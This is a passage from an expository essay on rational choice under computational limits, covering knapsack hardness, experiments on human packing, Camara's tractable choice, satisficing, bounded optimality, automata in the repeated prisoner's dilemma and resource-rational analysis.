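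He ends up instead measuring how much money a choice forgoes compared with what the alternative would have brought in the same circumstances. The rational choice is the one that forgoes less. The last game has two envelopes, X and Y. Y always contains $20. X contains $100 if the predictor expects you to take Y, and otherwise nothing. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

| Choice | Average winnings | What the alternative would have brought | Thrown away |
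|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Carl therefore takes both boxes, either door, and envelope X. He says rational people create wealth, which isn't the same as having it. An heir, for example, can be rich without being a wise investor. By this measure Iris should refuse to pay, since paying creates nothing and costs $100.

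The comparison with the heir works well for the boxes, since the million is either there or not before anyone chooses. The measure is harder to accept in the case of the envelopes. Carl prefers an average of $10 to a certain $20 because he would have more to regret if he took the $20. Eve finds this silly, and it is hard to see what someone who wants only money would gain by agreeing with Carl.

### What a neutral test would need

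Before results could decide between definitions without favouring one from the start, the two sides would have to agree on:

- What to vary: acts, plans, preferences or whole theories.
- When the experiment starts. Before the driver decides, being willing to pay helps Iris. Once she is home, it only costs her money.
- Which problems to include, and how common each one is. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair problem.
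- What counts as success. It could be wealth held or wealth created, and if people's preferences change, we need to know whether to use the old ones or the new ones.

The first two points nearly decide the result. Carl wins Newcomb's problem if we vary acts after the prediction, and loses if we vary theories before it. The two sides are therefore unlikely to agree on these points in the abstract, but a practical purpose can settle them. Parents deciding what sort of person to bring up are choosing between dispositions, before most of the predictions about their child have been made. A friend advising Iris on her doorstep can only help her choose an act.

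David Velleman objects to using results to justify a rule of choice. If we choose a rule because it brings success, we are already applying a rule of choice, and the correctness of such a rule is what we wanted to establish. Verbeek thinks this reasoning begs the question only against someone who regards accepting a rule as a matter of truth, which a pragmatist does not. But he agrees with Velleman that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to be rational, just as a well-founded belief can be false and a careless one true. He requires instead a justified belief that the rule will succeed. Whether that belief is justified can depend on when one asks. Iris has every reason at the roadside to believe that always choosing the best act will fail her, but no reason to believe it at home.

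## When the maximum cannot be computed

Whether a definition ranks acts, plans or dispositions, it requires the agent to pick the highest-ranked one. In the examples so far, finding that one took a few lines of arithmetic. In many ordinary problems, each option is just as easy to evaluate, but there are far too many to evaluate one by one.

Kira is packing for a hike and can carry 10 kg. A tent weighs 6 kg and is worth 14 to her. A stove and a camera weigh 5 kg each and are worth 10 each. The tent is worth the most per kilogram, but if she packs it first, nothing else fits and the total value is 14. The stove and the camera together are worth 20. She can confirm that this is the best choice by checking all eight combinations.

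Each extra item doubles the number of combinations:

| Items | Combinations | Time to check them at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and they have methods that skip most of the combinations. One method fills in a table with a row for each item and a column for each possible total weight. It is quick if the weights are small whole numbers, but each extra digit in the weights makes the table ten times as wide. No known method is efficient for every knapsack problem, where "efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

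There is reason to doubt that an efficient method exists. Suppose we ask only whether Kira can pack things worth at least 20. Finding a suitable set may be hard, but if somebody shows her one, she can check it by adding up. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has evidence that can be checked efficiently, and P is the class of those that can be answered efficiently. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would yield one for every question in NP, including many about routes and timetables that people have worked on for decades. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, and whether it does was still an open question in early December 2026. Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that the two classes differ. All the hardness results below assume that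 they differ, or something related.

### How people pack

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, give a problem with ten items and a weight limit of 265:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

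The items are in order of value per unit of weight. Someone who takes them in that order packs the first five, worth 322, and has 42 units of weight left, one too few for item 9. The best set is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375.

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight problems of this kind. Each person had two attempts at each problem, with a limit of four minutes, and earned up to $4 an attempt depending on how close they came to the best value. They found the best set in 37.4% of attempts. Picking sets at random would have found it in about 10%, given as many tries as people made.

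The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the minimum number of items a person must place correctly so that adding the rest in order of value per weight produces the best set. In the ten-item problem that number is three, because adding items in that order would wrongly include item 1 as long as there was room for it. Bossaerts and colleagues report that success fell from about 77% when the number was zero to about 7% when it was four. In *Not so smart?*, a drug trial that used knapsack problems, participants solved 50.3% of them and again did worse on the harder ones.

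Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, wanted a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any particular solution method. They asked people yes-or-no questions about knapsacks, routes through 20 cities and a logic puzzle. Such questions tend to be hardest for computers when the constraints are just tight enough that "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. People also made more mistakes on those questions, and spent longer on them in the two tasks where they could choose how much time to take.

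These experiments are good evidence that people often fail to maximise, but weaker evidence that they choose badly. The sets that Murawski and Bossaerts' participants submitted were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random. Participants even came closer to the maximum on the problems where they found the best set least often. Efficient methods can guarantee 99% of the best value in knapsack problems, but Bossaerts and colleagues point out that for many other problems even a good approximation is intractable.

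### Deciding things separately

Kira knew what every item was worth, whereas the agents in Camara's paper make many uncertain choices at once. The paper is about which utility functions they can maximise efficiently.

In one of his examples, someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, and values that piece at 1. For each kind of fruit, she chooses whether to receive a piece if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. With an apple and a pear, she should take the apple on heads and the pear on tails, which guarantees her 1. But if she thinks about each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good, so she may choose heads for both, which has an expected utility of 0.5. Deciding each part of a problem as though the others did not exist is called narrow bracketing.

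With two fruits the answer is obvious. To show that larger problems of this kind are hard, Camara turns a known puzzle into a set of choices:

1. Start with a list of statements such as "A is true or B is false". The puzzle is to make each letter true or false so that as many statements as possible hold. It is NP-hard.
2. Let each statement correspond to one state of the world, all equally likely.
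3. For each letter, offer a choice between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery. Each pays 1 in the states whose statements that choice would satisfy, and nothing in the others.
4. If the agent wants at least one payment and doesn't care about more, her expected utility is the share of statements that hold. By maximising it, she solves the puzzle.

Camara extends this to every utility function that treats the parts alike and isn't a simple sum. If P differs from NP, an agent whose parts are interchangeable can be both tractable and consistent with expected utility only if her utility function has the form

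u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)

and an agent with such a function chooses exactly as though she bracketed narrowly. This is very restrictive. An investor who cares only about her total income fits the formula only if she is indifferent to risk.

If the parts are not interchangeable, there is a little more freedom. Someone choosing a home, sunscreen and a winter coat can work out what she would buy in each place and then choose the place. This method stays efficient as long as each choice depends on only a few later ones. Under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Camara proves that all tractable choice consistent with expected utility amounts to this more flexible kind of bracketing.

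### Doing better by being inconsistent

Most people's utility functions are probably not of the right form, so people can't maximise them in the time available. They could maximise a simpler function instead, which would at least keep their choices consistent. Camara shows that they can lose too much utility this way, and the numbers in his proof are a good example.

Suppose Kira enters 98 raffles, all settled by a single draw of a number from 1 to 100. Her utility is the square root of her total winnings in pounds. In the first raffle, she chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if the number is 1 and a ticket that pays £1 if it is 99 or 100. In the second, she chooses between a ticket for number 2 and the same ticket for 99 or 100, and so on up to number 98.

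If she decides on each raffle separately, she always takes the ticket with two winning numbers. She then has a 2% chance of £98 and otherwise wins nothing, so her expected utility is 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.198.

Suppose she instead uses what computer scientists call a greedy rule. She goes through the raffles in order and picks the ticket that adds most to her expected utility, given the tickets she already has, ignoring the raffles still to come. She picks the pair in the first raffle. In the second, another ticket on the pair would raise her utility from 1 to 1.41 on two numbers, adding about 0.0083 to her expected utility. A ticket on number 2 would raise her utility from 0 to 1 on one number, adding 0.01, so she picks that. She continues in the same way and ends up with £1 on 99 of the 100 numbers. Her expected utility is then 0.99, which is the maximum and five times what she gets by bracketing.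 With 9,998 raffles and 10,000 numbers, the maximum would be fifty times what she gets by bracketing.

The greedy rule doesn't always find the maximum, but for functions like Kira's it always achieves at least half of it. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no rule that is both tractable and consistent with expected utility can guarantee any fixed share of the maximum as the number of decisions grows. The greedy rule can do so because it is not consistent with expected utility. It gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which violates continuity.

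A "share of the maximum" depends on where zero is set, and Camara sets it at getting nothing. His second argument doesn't need a zero. Given any tractable rule that is consistent with expected utility, an agent can, in each problem, work out what that rule and the greedy rule would choose, then take whichever choice is better by her real utility function. The combined rule never does worse than the consistent one and sometimes does better. The money pump was supposed to show that inconsistency costs Ella money, but if her time is limited, consistency can leave her worse off.

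### Two acts and a complicated forecast

Even a choice between two acts, like Ann's umbrella problem, can be hard to compute. We gave Ann the probability of 0.6, but suppose she has to work it out from a forecast, and knows only the program that turns the weather and some random errors into forecasts. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves that no efficient method finds the best act after every forecast from every such program, unless one act is best in every state. (The proof assumes that P differs from a larger class called PP, which is true if P ≠ NP.) The result applies to Ann's choice because taking the umbrella is best in rain and leaving it is best in the dry. It holds even if the program can produce only two different forecasts.

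Accepting a good approximation doesn't help much. With her original utilities, Ann can guarantee half of the best expected utility by taking the umbrella whatever the forecast. If P ≠ NP, guaranteeing more than half after every forecast is intractable. She can do better by running the program many times and counting the outcomes, if the program has a limited number of possible forecasts and she accepts a small risk of a poor choice.

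### Avoiding the worst response

Deciding whether a game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which every player makes a definite choice, is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. One might hope to make the problem easier by requiring less of the players. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) requires only that no player chooses their worst response, an act that does strictly worse than every other act available to them.

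It may even be impossible for every player to avoid their worst response. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 each choose 0, 1 or 2. Each adds their own player number to the sum of all three choices, divides by 3, and receives the remainder. If everyone chooses 0, the players get 1, 2 and 0 respectively. Player 3 would have got 1 or 2 by choosing anything else, so 0 was that player's worst response. Whatever the three choose, one of them always makes their worst response.

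Ahunbay and colleagues build large games out of such groups. All the players can avoid their worst responses only if their choices together solve a logic puzzle, so deciding whether a game allows this also decides whether the puzzle has a solution. The problem is therefore NP-complete too, for any fixed number of acts per player, as the number of players grows. In games where all the players share one utility function, such play always exists, but finding it is as hard as finding a pure equilibrium.

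They also found some exceptions:

- In some networks, each player's result depends on only a few neighbours. If everyone has at most three neighbours and at least 28 acts, play without worst responses always exists and a randomised method finds it quickly. Deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium is still NP-complete.
- It is easier to satisfy only some of the players. If everyone has ten acts, a randomised method can quickly find play in which 90% of players avoid their worst response. Guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. For best responses, the limit is 10%.
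- If each player has more acts than there are players, play without worst responses always exists, by an earlier result. Whether one can find it efficiently is an open question.

Ahunbay and colleagues conclude that either the players or somebody advising them would have to solve an intractable problem. That is right about the group, but a single player who knows what the others are doing can find her worst act by checking each act available to her. The difficulty is in making everybody's choices consistent with one another. The result therefore counts against definitions that require rational players to reach an equilibrium, and much less against one that requires only that each player give a best response to her own beliefs.

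### From "cannot compute it" to "need not do it"

One could argue that rationality still requires the maximum, because agents don't have to compute it in order to choose it. The starlings that chose between walking and flying behaved as though they were maximising a rate, presumably without calculating it. Perhaps people also choose *as if* they maximised, through habit or instinct.

Bossaerts and colleagues call this a false defence. If someone's choices always match the solution to an intractable problem, then she has somehow solved it, so it was not intractable. Camara makes a similar reply to the objection that people are not computers. If a person could make such choices, we could describe our hardest scheduling problems to her as menus and read the answers from her choices.

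This reply works against the claim that anyone maximises across every problem she might face, but not against the claim that she maximises in a narrow range of familiar problems, because a habit can store the answers to those. Evolution or training might have supplied the habit, but that doesn't extend the range very far. Camara's later theorems show that maximising remains intractable even when the agent has some help prepared in advance, as long as the help isn't too long.

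A related complaint is that hardness results concern the worst cases, which may be rare. Camara responds in *Tractable Choice* by imagining a method that solves 99% of problems in a minute and needs a year for the rest. A sensible person would stop the method after a minute and, if it had not finished, pick something reasonable. She would not be maximising, because the usual definition requires the best option every time. The complaint is therefore a request for a more lenient definition of rationality.

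If the "as if" defence fails, one can appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. Nobody can always find the maximum, so nobody is required to. But in the ten-item problem, Kira can pack items 2, 5 and 8, since they fit and nothing prevents her from picking them up. She may be unable to discover in time that they are the best choice, just as someone can dial the right code on a lock without knowing which code it is. Camara notes that tractability never rules out the best choice in a single problem, because a method could have that one answer stored. So the principle rules out a requirement to *have a method* that always finds the maximum. Whether it also rules out a requirement to pack those three items depends on whether "can" includes being able to find out that they are best. If failing the requirement is supposed to make Kira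 irrational, "can" should include this, because blaming her for not finishing a calculation she had no time to do seems as unfair as blaming her for missing evidence she could not have had.

A defender of the definition can accept this and treat the maximum as a standard for judging choices instead of a procedure for making them. This reply is good but incomplete. Murawski and Bossaerts had to know the maximum to report that people achieved 97.4% of it, and Camara also measures the greedy rule against the maximum when arguing for it. The standard is useful even to someone who doesn't know the maximum. If Kira could cut up the ten items, she would pack the first five and fill the remaining 42 units with part of item 6, for a total value of 380.8. No set of whole items that fits can be worth more than that. So if she finds that items 1, 2, 4 and 8 fit and are worth 362, she knows that she has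 at least 95% of the maximum and can decide whether to keep looking.

But a standard for choices does not by itself define a rational agent. If only maximisers are rational, Kira is not rational when she works hard and packs 362, and neither is somebody who throws in whatever is nearest, but a lucky guesser who packs 375 is. Luck, or at least not knowing, seems to have played a part in the experiment too, since 31.2% of the people who found the best set at their first attempt missed it at their second. To distinguish Kira from the careless packer and the lucky guesser, a definition has to judge how an agent searches and when it stops, as proposals such as satisficing and bounded optimality try to do.

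## Definitions for agents with limited computation

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", wanted to replace the perfect maximiser of economics with a standard that real organisms could meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 statement of the task, which was to find a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing power that organisms actually have in their environments.

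### Satisficing

Simon's own proposal was satisficing. An agent sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches the level, so it doesn't need to know the maximum. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If the second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, she takes it without looking at the other five. Kira, who packed items worth 362 when the best set was worth 375, satisficed if her aspiration level was 350.

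But the careless packer also satisfices if his level is low enough, and a level of 375 would make Kira search for the maximum again. The definition is therefore incomplete without a way to set the level.

A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, and the effort of searching could determine how good that must be. Suppose Kira is choosing a campsite. The quality of each site is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and each visit takes effort equivalent to 0.2 points of quality. If she sets a minimum of 8, she needs five visits on average and ends up with a site worth 9 on average, so she nets 9 − 1 = 8. A minimum of 9 nets 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, and a minimum of 6 nets 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. The best minimum is 8, because once she has a site worth 8, another visit would bring an expected improvement of exactly 0.2, which only offsets the effort. If each visit took effort equivalent to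 0.8 points, the best minimum would be 6. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with a suitable, adjustable minimum is the best strategy for certain problems where gathering information uses resources.

This answer turns satisficing into a kind of maximising, and Kira can use it only if she knows how campsites vary and can do the calculation. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best satisficing level does not change the rest of the agent's design. For example, someone who visits the sites in a foolish order will do badly whatever level they choose.

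### Right in the end, however late

Suppose a machine has to choose an act, and each second it spends choosing lowers the value of the result by 1. It can run two programs:

| | Value of the act it finds | Time taken | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow program | 10 | 8 seconds | 2 |
| Fast program | 7 | 1 second | 6 |

A perfectly rational agent would pick the act worth 10 at once, but neither program can do that. If the machine satisfices with a level of 7, it can act on the fast program's answer, but with a level of 8 it has to wait for the slow program's.

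Russell and Subramanian call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns the act that would have been best when it started deliberating. Much of artificial intelligence research had aimed at this standard, and a real program can meet it, unlike perfect rationality. If 10 is the most that any act is worth, the slow program is calculatively rational and the fast one isn't, although the fast one leaves the machine better off by 4.

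A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and so lose on time. The definition causes no problems when nothing changes while the agent thinks. Some researchers suggested considering only environments simple enough that the delay does not matter, but that excludes most situations in which people and machines have to act.

### Counting the cost of thinking

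In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, the ordinary kind, from "type II", which maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. By the type II standard, the machine should run the fast program, since 6 is greater than 2.

Savage had worried about such costs in the 1960s. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. Suppose the prize is $10 and working out the digit would take $12 worth of her time. A guess has a 1/10 chance of being right, so it is worth $1, while working out the digit loses her $2. Yet the ordinary theory requires her to bet on the correct digit, because it requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove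 it. Giving each digit a probability of 1/10, as this calculation does, already conflicts with the ordinary theory, which gives the correct digit a probability of 1.

Type II rationality also leads to a regress, because comparing the two programs takes time. If the comparison takes one second, the machine ends up with 5. If it takes five seconds, the machine ends up with 1, and would have done better to run the slow program straight away. So it should first work out whether to make the comparison, which also takes time, and so on. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. A type II rational chess program would examine exactly the lines of play that lead to the best move it could find in the time allowed, and it is hard to see how it could identify them without examining many others.

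A fixed rule can stop the regress. Lieder and Griffiths describe one that Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed in 2005, under which an agent takes another step of thinking only if it expects the immediate improvement to outweigh the time and effort involved. This rule takes little computation to apply, but it is short-sighted. If the slow program runs in eight steps and produces nothing until the last, an agent following the rule never starts it, even when delay does almost no harm. The rule may still be a good one across many decisions, but defending it on those grounds means judging the program that makes the decisions instead of each decision separately.

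### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's own definition does this. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and **E** the set of environments it might face, each with a probability p(E). A program is bounded optimal if it is

argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l in L

where

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that results when M runs l in E)

"Argmax" means whichever program makes V largest. U is the designer's utility function. It needs no separate term for thinking time, because histories in which the machine acts late already have lower utility. Perfect rationality maximises the same V over every possible way of turning observations into acts, including those that no program could carry out in time on M.

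If the machine's only options are to run the slow program, the fast program, or one after the other, the fast program alone is bounded optimal. Running both takes nine seconds and leaves a net value of 10 − 9 = 1. Russell and Subramanian prove that when a machine runs complete procedures in sequence and each second reduces the value by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value after that deduction.

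A sequence of programs can do better than a single program when the machine doesn't know how long it has. Suppose the value no longer falls, but a deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The machine then acts on the best answer it has, or gets nothing if it has none. The fast program alone is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and the slow one 0.2 × 10 = 2. Running the fast one and then the slow one is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.6. Russell and Subramanian found the same advantage in a simulated mail sorter, where the next letter could arrive at any time. With about six letters a minute, the best sequence of address-reading networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

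Bounded optimality also stops the regress, because the machine never has to work out whether its own checking is worthwhile. Suppose each second of delay lowers utility by 1 in half of the environments and by 0.1 in the rest. The fast program then averages 6.45 and the slow one 5.6. A third program spends half a second finding out which kind of environment it is in, then acts as the better of the other two would there. It averages about 7.3, so the half-second of checking is worthwhile.

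Somebody still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian consider chess under tournament rules on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Only finitely many programs fit, so at least one of them has the best expected score, but Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't yet identify it. The best program is a reasonable goal for a designer, but it sets a severe test of whether a person is rational. Kira passes only if no program her brain could run would pack better on average, and there is almost certainly one that would. The definition at least distinguishes her from the lucky guesser, because guessing is a poor program even if it sometimes finds the best set.

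Small changes in the hardware can also change which program is best. If the machine were three times as fast, the slow program would leave about 7.3 and the fast one about 6.7. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, in all sufficiently complex environments, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine.

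Russell and Subramanian also show how to build a program that meets this standard whatever the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four and eight seconds, and so on. In the example, it runs the fast program three times and then the slow one, which takes 11 seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, the first answer arrives after 0.25 seconds and the better one after 2.75, so the machine always has an answer at least as good as the original machine could have had by then. If instead each second of delay makes an answer less useful, the program also needs a rule for when to stop, and they give it an aspiration level. The designer then has to decide what sets that level.

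### Players that cannot count to the end

Limits on programs can also change what happens in games. The usual argument is that two perfectly rational players who know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times will defect every time. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect in it. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round.

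The game theorist Abraham Neyman published an exception in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). In his version of the game, each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies whether to cooperate or defect, and which state follows each possible move by the other player.

The limit matters, for example, in a 100-round game with the payoffs from earlier: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. An automaton that cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever, needs only two states. Two players who both use it get 300 each. Against this automaton, a player who cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last gets 99 × 3 + 5 = 302. Defecting first in round 99 brings 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, which is no gain,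 and defecting earlier is worse. But an automaton that defects only in round 100 needs 100 states to distinguish that round from the 99 before it. If neither player can have more than 99 states, neither can gain by switching, so cooperating throughout is an equilibrium.

The theorem also covers many automata that are large enough to count to the last round. Russell and Subramanian report that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, and they credit the proof to Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis in 1994. Roughly, the players have to keep up a complicated pattern of moves, which uses the states they would need for counting.

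*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* requires only one of the two automata to have a size limit that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that both limits are at least the number of rounds. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full range of possible average payoffs that give each player at least what he could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that range includes both nearly 3 each and 1 each, so limited players can cooperate in equilibrium but don't have to.

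These players maximise their payoffs strictly and, unlike Gauthier's constrained maximisers, don't depend on others detecting their dispositions. But the theorem limits only the automata, and still assumes that each player picks a best response from all those allowed, however hard it is to find.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people. Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic for a brain B in a given situation as

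argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, taken over all heuristics that B can carry out

where E stands for an expected value and the cost is what the same time and mental resources would have been worth elsewhere. They derive this from a definition that ranks whole minds by the expected utility of a lifetime, by treating life as a series of separate episodes. Another version averages over all the environments that fit what the person has had a chance to learn.

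The formula looks like type II rationality, but nobody has to solve it before acting. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and development have mostly solved it already, so that the person just follows the heuristic. They use the formula in a method with five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and the ideal solution.
2. Propose which mental operations are available and what they cost.
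3. Work out which procedure makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions where the predictions fail, then repeat or stop.

In 2017 Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths applied the method to choices between bets. Participants saw a grid with a column for each bet and a row for each colour of ball that might come out of an urn. They knew how likely each colour was, but had to click on a cell to see its payoff. The researchers had a computer derive the best strategy from a description of the task and the costs of gathering information. When the stakes were low and one colour was very likely, the computer produced a strategy that nobody had described before. The person uncovers payoffs only for the most likely colour, and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy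 specifically on the kinds of problem where it was best.

Some made-up figures show why it works. Suppose 90% of the balls are brown and payoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 25 cents. A payoff for brown can change a bet's expected value by up to 22.5 cents, but a payoff for the other colour can change it by only 2.5. Once a player has found a bet that pays 22 cents on brown, the next brown payoff has a 12% chance of being higher, by 1.5 cents on average. Clicking to see it is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.12 × 1.5 ≈ 0.16 cents, and she should stop if the time and effort of clicking are worth more than that to her. This is satisficing with an aspiration level determined by that time and effort.

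The method can also show that people fall short of the best strategy. Lieder and Griffiths report that, in planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and chose the same steps as the best strategy about 55% of the time. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they collect more evidence than is worth their time, although psychologists often say that people decide too quickly.

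### Is it a standard or only a method?

Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a way to build models but not as a standard for judging people. He asks why anyone *ought* to maximise utility net of mental costs. The familiar arguments for expected utility, such as the representation theorems, are in dispute, and it isn't obvious that they carry over to this standard. If the standard is meant to be good for survival and reproduction, its defenders have to show that people who come closer to it survive and reproduce more, and using another calculation of costs and benefits to do so would be circular. Colombo also asks how far a person can fall short of the standard before it counts as an error, since even a resource-rational mind may use rough rules to choose among its heuristics.

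Lieder and Griffiths reply that expected utility theory justifies the standard, since a resource-rational mind achieves as much utility in the long run as it can. That answers someone who already accepts the utility function. But the theorems give a utility function only to agents with consistent preferences, and limited agents often lack the computation to be consistent, as Camara's raffles showed. For such agents, u has to come from another source, such as a designer or a direct measure of what the person wants.

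They also say that they never set out to prove people rational, and that they assume optimality only to help them search for models. This is a good defence of the method, but in places they go further. For example, they propose that psychologists redefine "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality, which makes resource rationality a standard for judging people.

In a commentary published with the article by Lieder and Griffiths, Dobromir Rahnev objects that a researcher who can choose the costs afterwards can make most laboratory behaviour look close to rational. Suppose Lena runs the slow program and ends up with 2 when she could have had 6. A researcher can suggest that her cost of delay is only 0.3 a second, which makes the slow program worth 7.6 to her and the fast one 6.7. If she had run the fast program, the researcher could have made that choice look rational with any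 cost above 3/7, or about 0.43, a second. Adjusting the cost makes Lena's choice look rational, just as adjusting the utilities did for Ann when she threw her umbrella in the river. Rahnev says that a claim about whether people are rational needs a model with every number fixed in advance, and that very few papers test one.

Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs make a related complaint, that nothing limits what researchers may count as a constraint. Researchers assume limited time when they study decisions, limited storage when they study memory, and so on. Bates and his colleagues would use a single constraint throughout, the amount of information that a mental channel can carry.

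Lieder and Griffiths answer that time and memory are different kinds of constraint. They agree that researchers should measure constraints independently where possible and otherwise judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not built to fit. If Lena would pay 1 a second to shorten any other wait, for instance, a cost of 0.3 is not credible. They admit that such measurements are still difficult. Their reply answers Rahnev's objection for studies that follow these practices, but a model whose costs are inferred only from the behaviour it explains gives no evidence that the behaviour was rational.

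### Heuristics without an optimum

In the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's approach, ecological rationality, people have a collection of simple heuristics, and using one is rational if it suits the structure of the environment. This definition doesn't depend on a best possible program. One heuristic, take-the-best, compares two options on the most useful clue and ignores everything else unless the options tie on that clue.

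Suppose Kira is choosing between two mountain huts. One has a good review but no warden or stove, and the other has a warden and a stove but no good review. If a good review adds 4 to a hut's quality, a warden 2 and a stove 1, the first hut scores 4 and the second 3. The take-the-best heuristic picks the first hut on the review alone. With these weights it always agrees with the full sum, because the review outweighs the other two features together and the warden outweighs the stove. If the features add 3, 2 and 2 instead, the second hut is better by 4 to 3, but take-the-best still picks the first. The heuristic can beat a full weighing when Kira has seen few huts, because she may estimate the weights badly.

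On this approach a researcher needs only to compare heuristics that people might actually use, without finding an optimum or deciding how heavily to count the effort of thinking. But judging whether a heuristic "suits the environment" still requires a measure of success. For huts it could be comfort, and for animals it could be fitness, but people's goals often differ from what served their genes. It is also unclear how someone should choose among heuristics. Having a separate one for every situation would take too many resources, and Lieder and Griffiths point out that selecting the right one would be hard. They regard their own theory as a non-standard version of ecological rationality that reintroduces the optimum.

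### Who sets the machine, the costs and the environments?

The designer of a mail sorter knows its hardware, what a jam costs and how often letters arrive, but nobody has written a comparable specification for Kira.

Her machine could be her brain alone, or her brain with pencil and paper. If it includes a phone that can check every combination, packing only 362 out of 375 is a plain mistake. Capacities also differ between people. Lieder and Griffiths warn that a strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in memory might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

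How much Kira loses by spending a second depends on what else she could do with it and how much she values that, so it again matters whose utility is used. If she is packing for an employer who wants to leave at once, a quick and careless method may be best for him even though it is poor for her.

The choice of environments can by itself determine whether an agent counts as rational. When critics pointed to everyday failures of memory, Lieder and Griffiths replied that human memory may be better suited to the problems that mattered in evolution, such as finding one's way, than to remembering ten-digit numbers. Forgetting a phone number is then a fault in modern life but perhaps not in the environments where memory evolved. If the range of environments is narrow enough, almost any program can be optimal. If **E** contains only the ten-item problem, the best program is "pack items 2, 5 and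 8", and the lucky guesser counts as perfectly rational.

So anyone who uses these definitions has to fix the range before looking at the behaviour, and make it wide enough that stored answers won't cover it. The right range depends on the purpose. Someone advising Kira should consider the trips she will take and the tools she will have with her, while a psychologist explaining her habits needs to know about the trips on which she formed them.
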